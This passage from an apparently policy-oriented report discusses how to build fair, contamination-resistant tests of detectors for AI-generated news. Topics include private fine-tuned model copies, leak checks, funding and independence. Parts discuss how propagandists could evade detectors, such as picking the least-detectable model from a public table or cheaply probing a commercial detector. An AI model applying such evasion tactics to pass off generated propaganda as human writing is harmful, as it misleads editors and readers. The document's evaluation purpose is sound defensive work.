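A combination of old and new text is more realistic. The 30,000 older articles can be used to test for very rare errors, and a few thousand recent ones to test for drift. If a detector flagged none of 3,000 recent articles, its false-positive rate on current news would probably be below 0.1%. A few hundred recent articles would be enough to detect a rise as large as the one Ren and colleagues measured over ten years of human writing, from 14% to 27%.

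News publishers may be able to supply recent articles with less work, because a publishing system that saves each draft already holds part of the record that Dycke and colleagues had to create. A publisher could share articles and their drafts with an evaluator, who could exclude any article in which a long passage appeared all at once. The sample would cover only publishers willing to share their drafts, and a reporter could still retype a chatbot's sentences.

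### Models that nobody outside can sample

A release calendar can't cover a private copy of an open model, such as the one CopyCop probably runs. Popular modified copies that anyone can download are a partial substitute, and Yu and colleagues included several in *EvoBench*, but detector makers can also download these copies and train on them.

An evaluator could make its own private copies instead. LMSYS spent about $300 training the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna in 2023, and Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 40,000 articles to write Italian news. If the evaluator never released its copies, no company could train on their output before the first test.

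One private copy would not be enough, because modifications affected detectors very differently in Yu and colleagues' tests. Five private copies with different base models would need 1,925 articles and cost about $720 per round. The evaluator should publish the worst result beside the average, since a propagandist's model could resemble any of the five or none of them.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

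NIST and PAN protect their test articles by having teams submit their detectors. This works for university teams, but a company that sells detection as an online service would have to hand over its main asset, so the detectors that newsrooms buy are the least likely to take part. NIST bans network access but makes an exception for approved systems that call models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini through connections NIST controls, which could let general-purpose models compete as detectors.

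Evaluators normally test a commercial detector by sending it the articles. The company then has every test article, though not the labels, and could add the articles to its training data, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators can reduce this risk by buying access through an ordinary customer account and generating new articles for every test.

The evaluator can also check whether test articles have leaked into a detector's training data. After a detector update, it runs the detector on 385 articles from the previous test and 385 new ones by the same generator. A detector that has learned the generator's style should do equally well on both sets. If it catches 97% of the old articles and 85% of the new ones, it has probably trained on the old ones.

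Human-written test articles are harder to keep out of detectors' training data, because almost all older news is online. Pangram's first training pool alone held about 28 million human documents. A detector trained on some of the test articles would seem to mislabel human writing less often than it really does. Newspaper archives that were never on the web would be a better source, if somebody paid to digitise them.

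### Who pays, and who stays independent

Public money supports both continuing contests. The European Commission and the German Research Foundation partly fund the work on PAN, and NIST is a US government agency. Iyer and colleagues recommend regular competitions to track progress in generation and detection. Neither PAN nor NIST has promised a test for every model release, and the delays to NIST's 2026 schedule suggest that a government programme would struggle to run one every week.

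Detector companies have the money and motive to keep testing their products, but they can't be the only judges of them. Their employees already contribute to some of the most informative studies. Two of the researchers on the newspaper study work on Pangram's detector, as does one on the December 2026 paper about frontier models. Both papers disclose the link, and their results are not always favorable to Pangram. Still, a company's own test of GPT-5.4 missed a failure that outsiders found in the same month.

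Vendors could share the cost without controlling the test, for instance through a fee that every vendor pays regardless of its results. They should not choose the articles, see them before the test or be able to withhold the findings. News agencies and large publishers could also contribute, since $39,000 a year is a small sum for a group of them.

NIST forbids participants to advertise their standing in its evaluation. This removes one incentive to train detectors for the test, but it also gives companies less reason to enter. An evaluator can test detectors without the companies' participation by buying access as a customer.

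### Would a public test help evaders?

Contests such as PAN's and NIST's reward people for writing text that detectors miss, and a regularly updated public table of detection rates would show propagandists which model is currently hardest to detect. NIST says it asks for misleading but believable articles so that researchers can train detectors on them, which addresses the concern about the contest texts but not the one about the table.

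An evader learns little from the table that they couldn't already buy, since checking whether Pangram flags an article costs about 38 cents. An editor can't measure a detector's miss rate this way, because nobody tells the editor which of the articles that passed were generated. Without a public test, editors would have kept trusting "human" verdicts in the spring of 2026 while the detector was missing most of GPT-5.4's abstracts.

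The evaluator could publish detection rates immediately and keep the articles and prompts private until the company has updated its detector. Other researchers need access in the meantime to check the work. PAN already handles its copyrighted texts this way, giving them to registered researchers who ask and forbidding redistribution.
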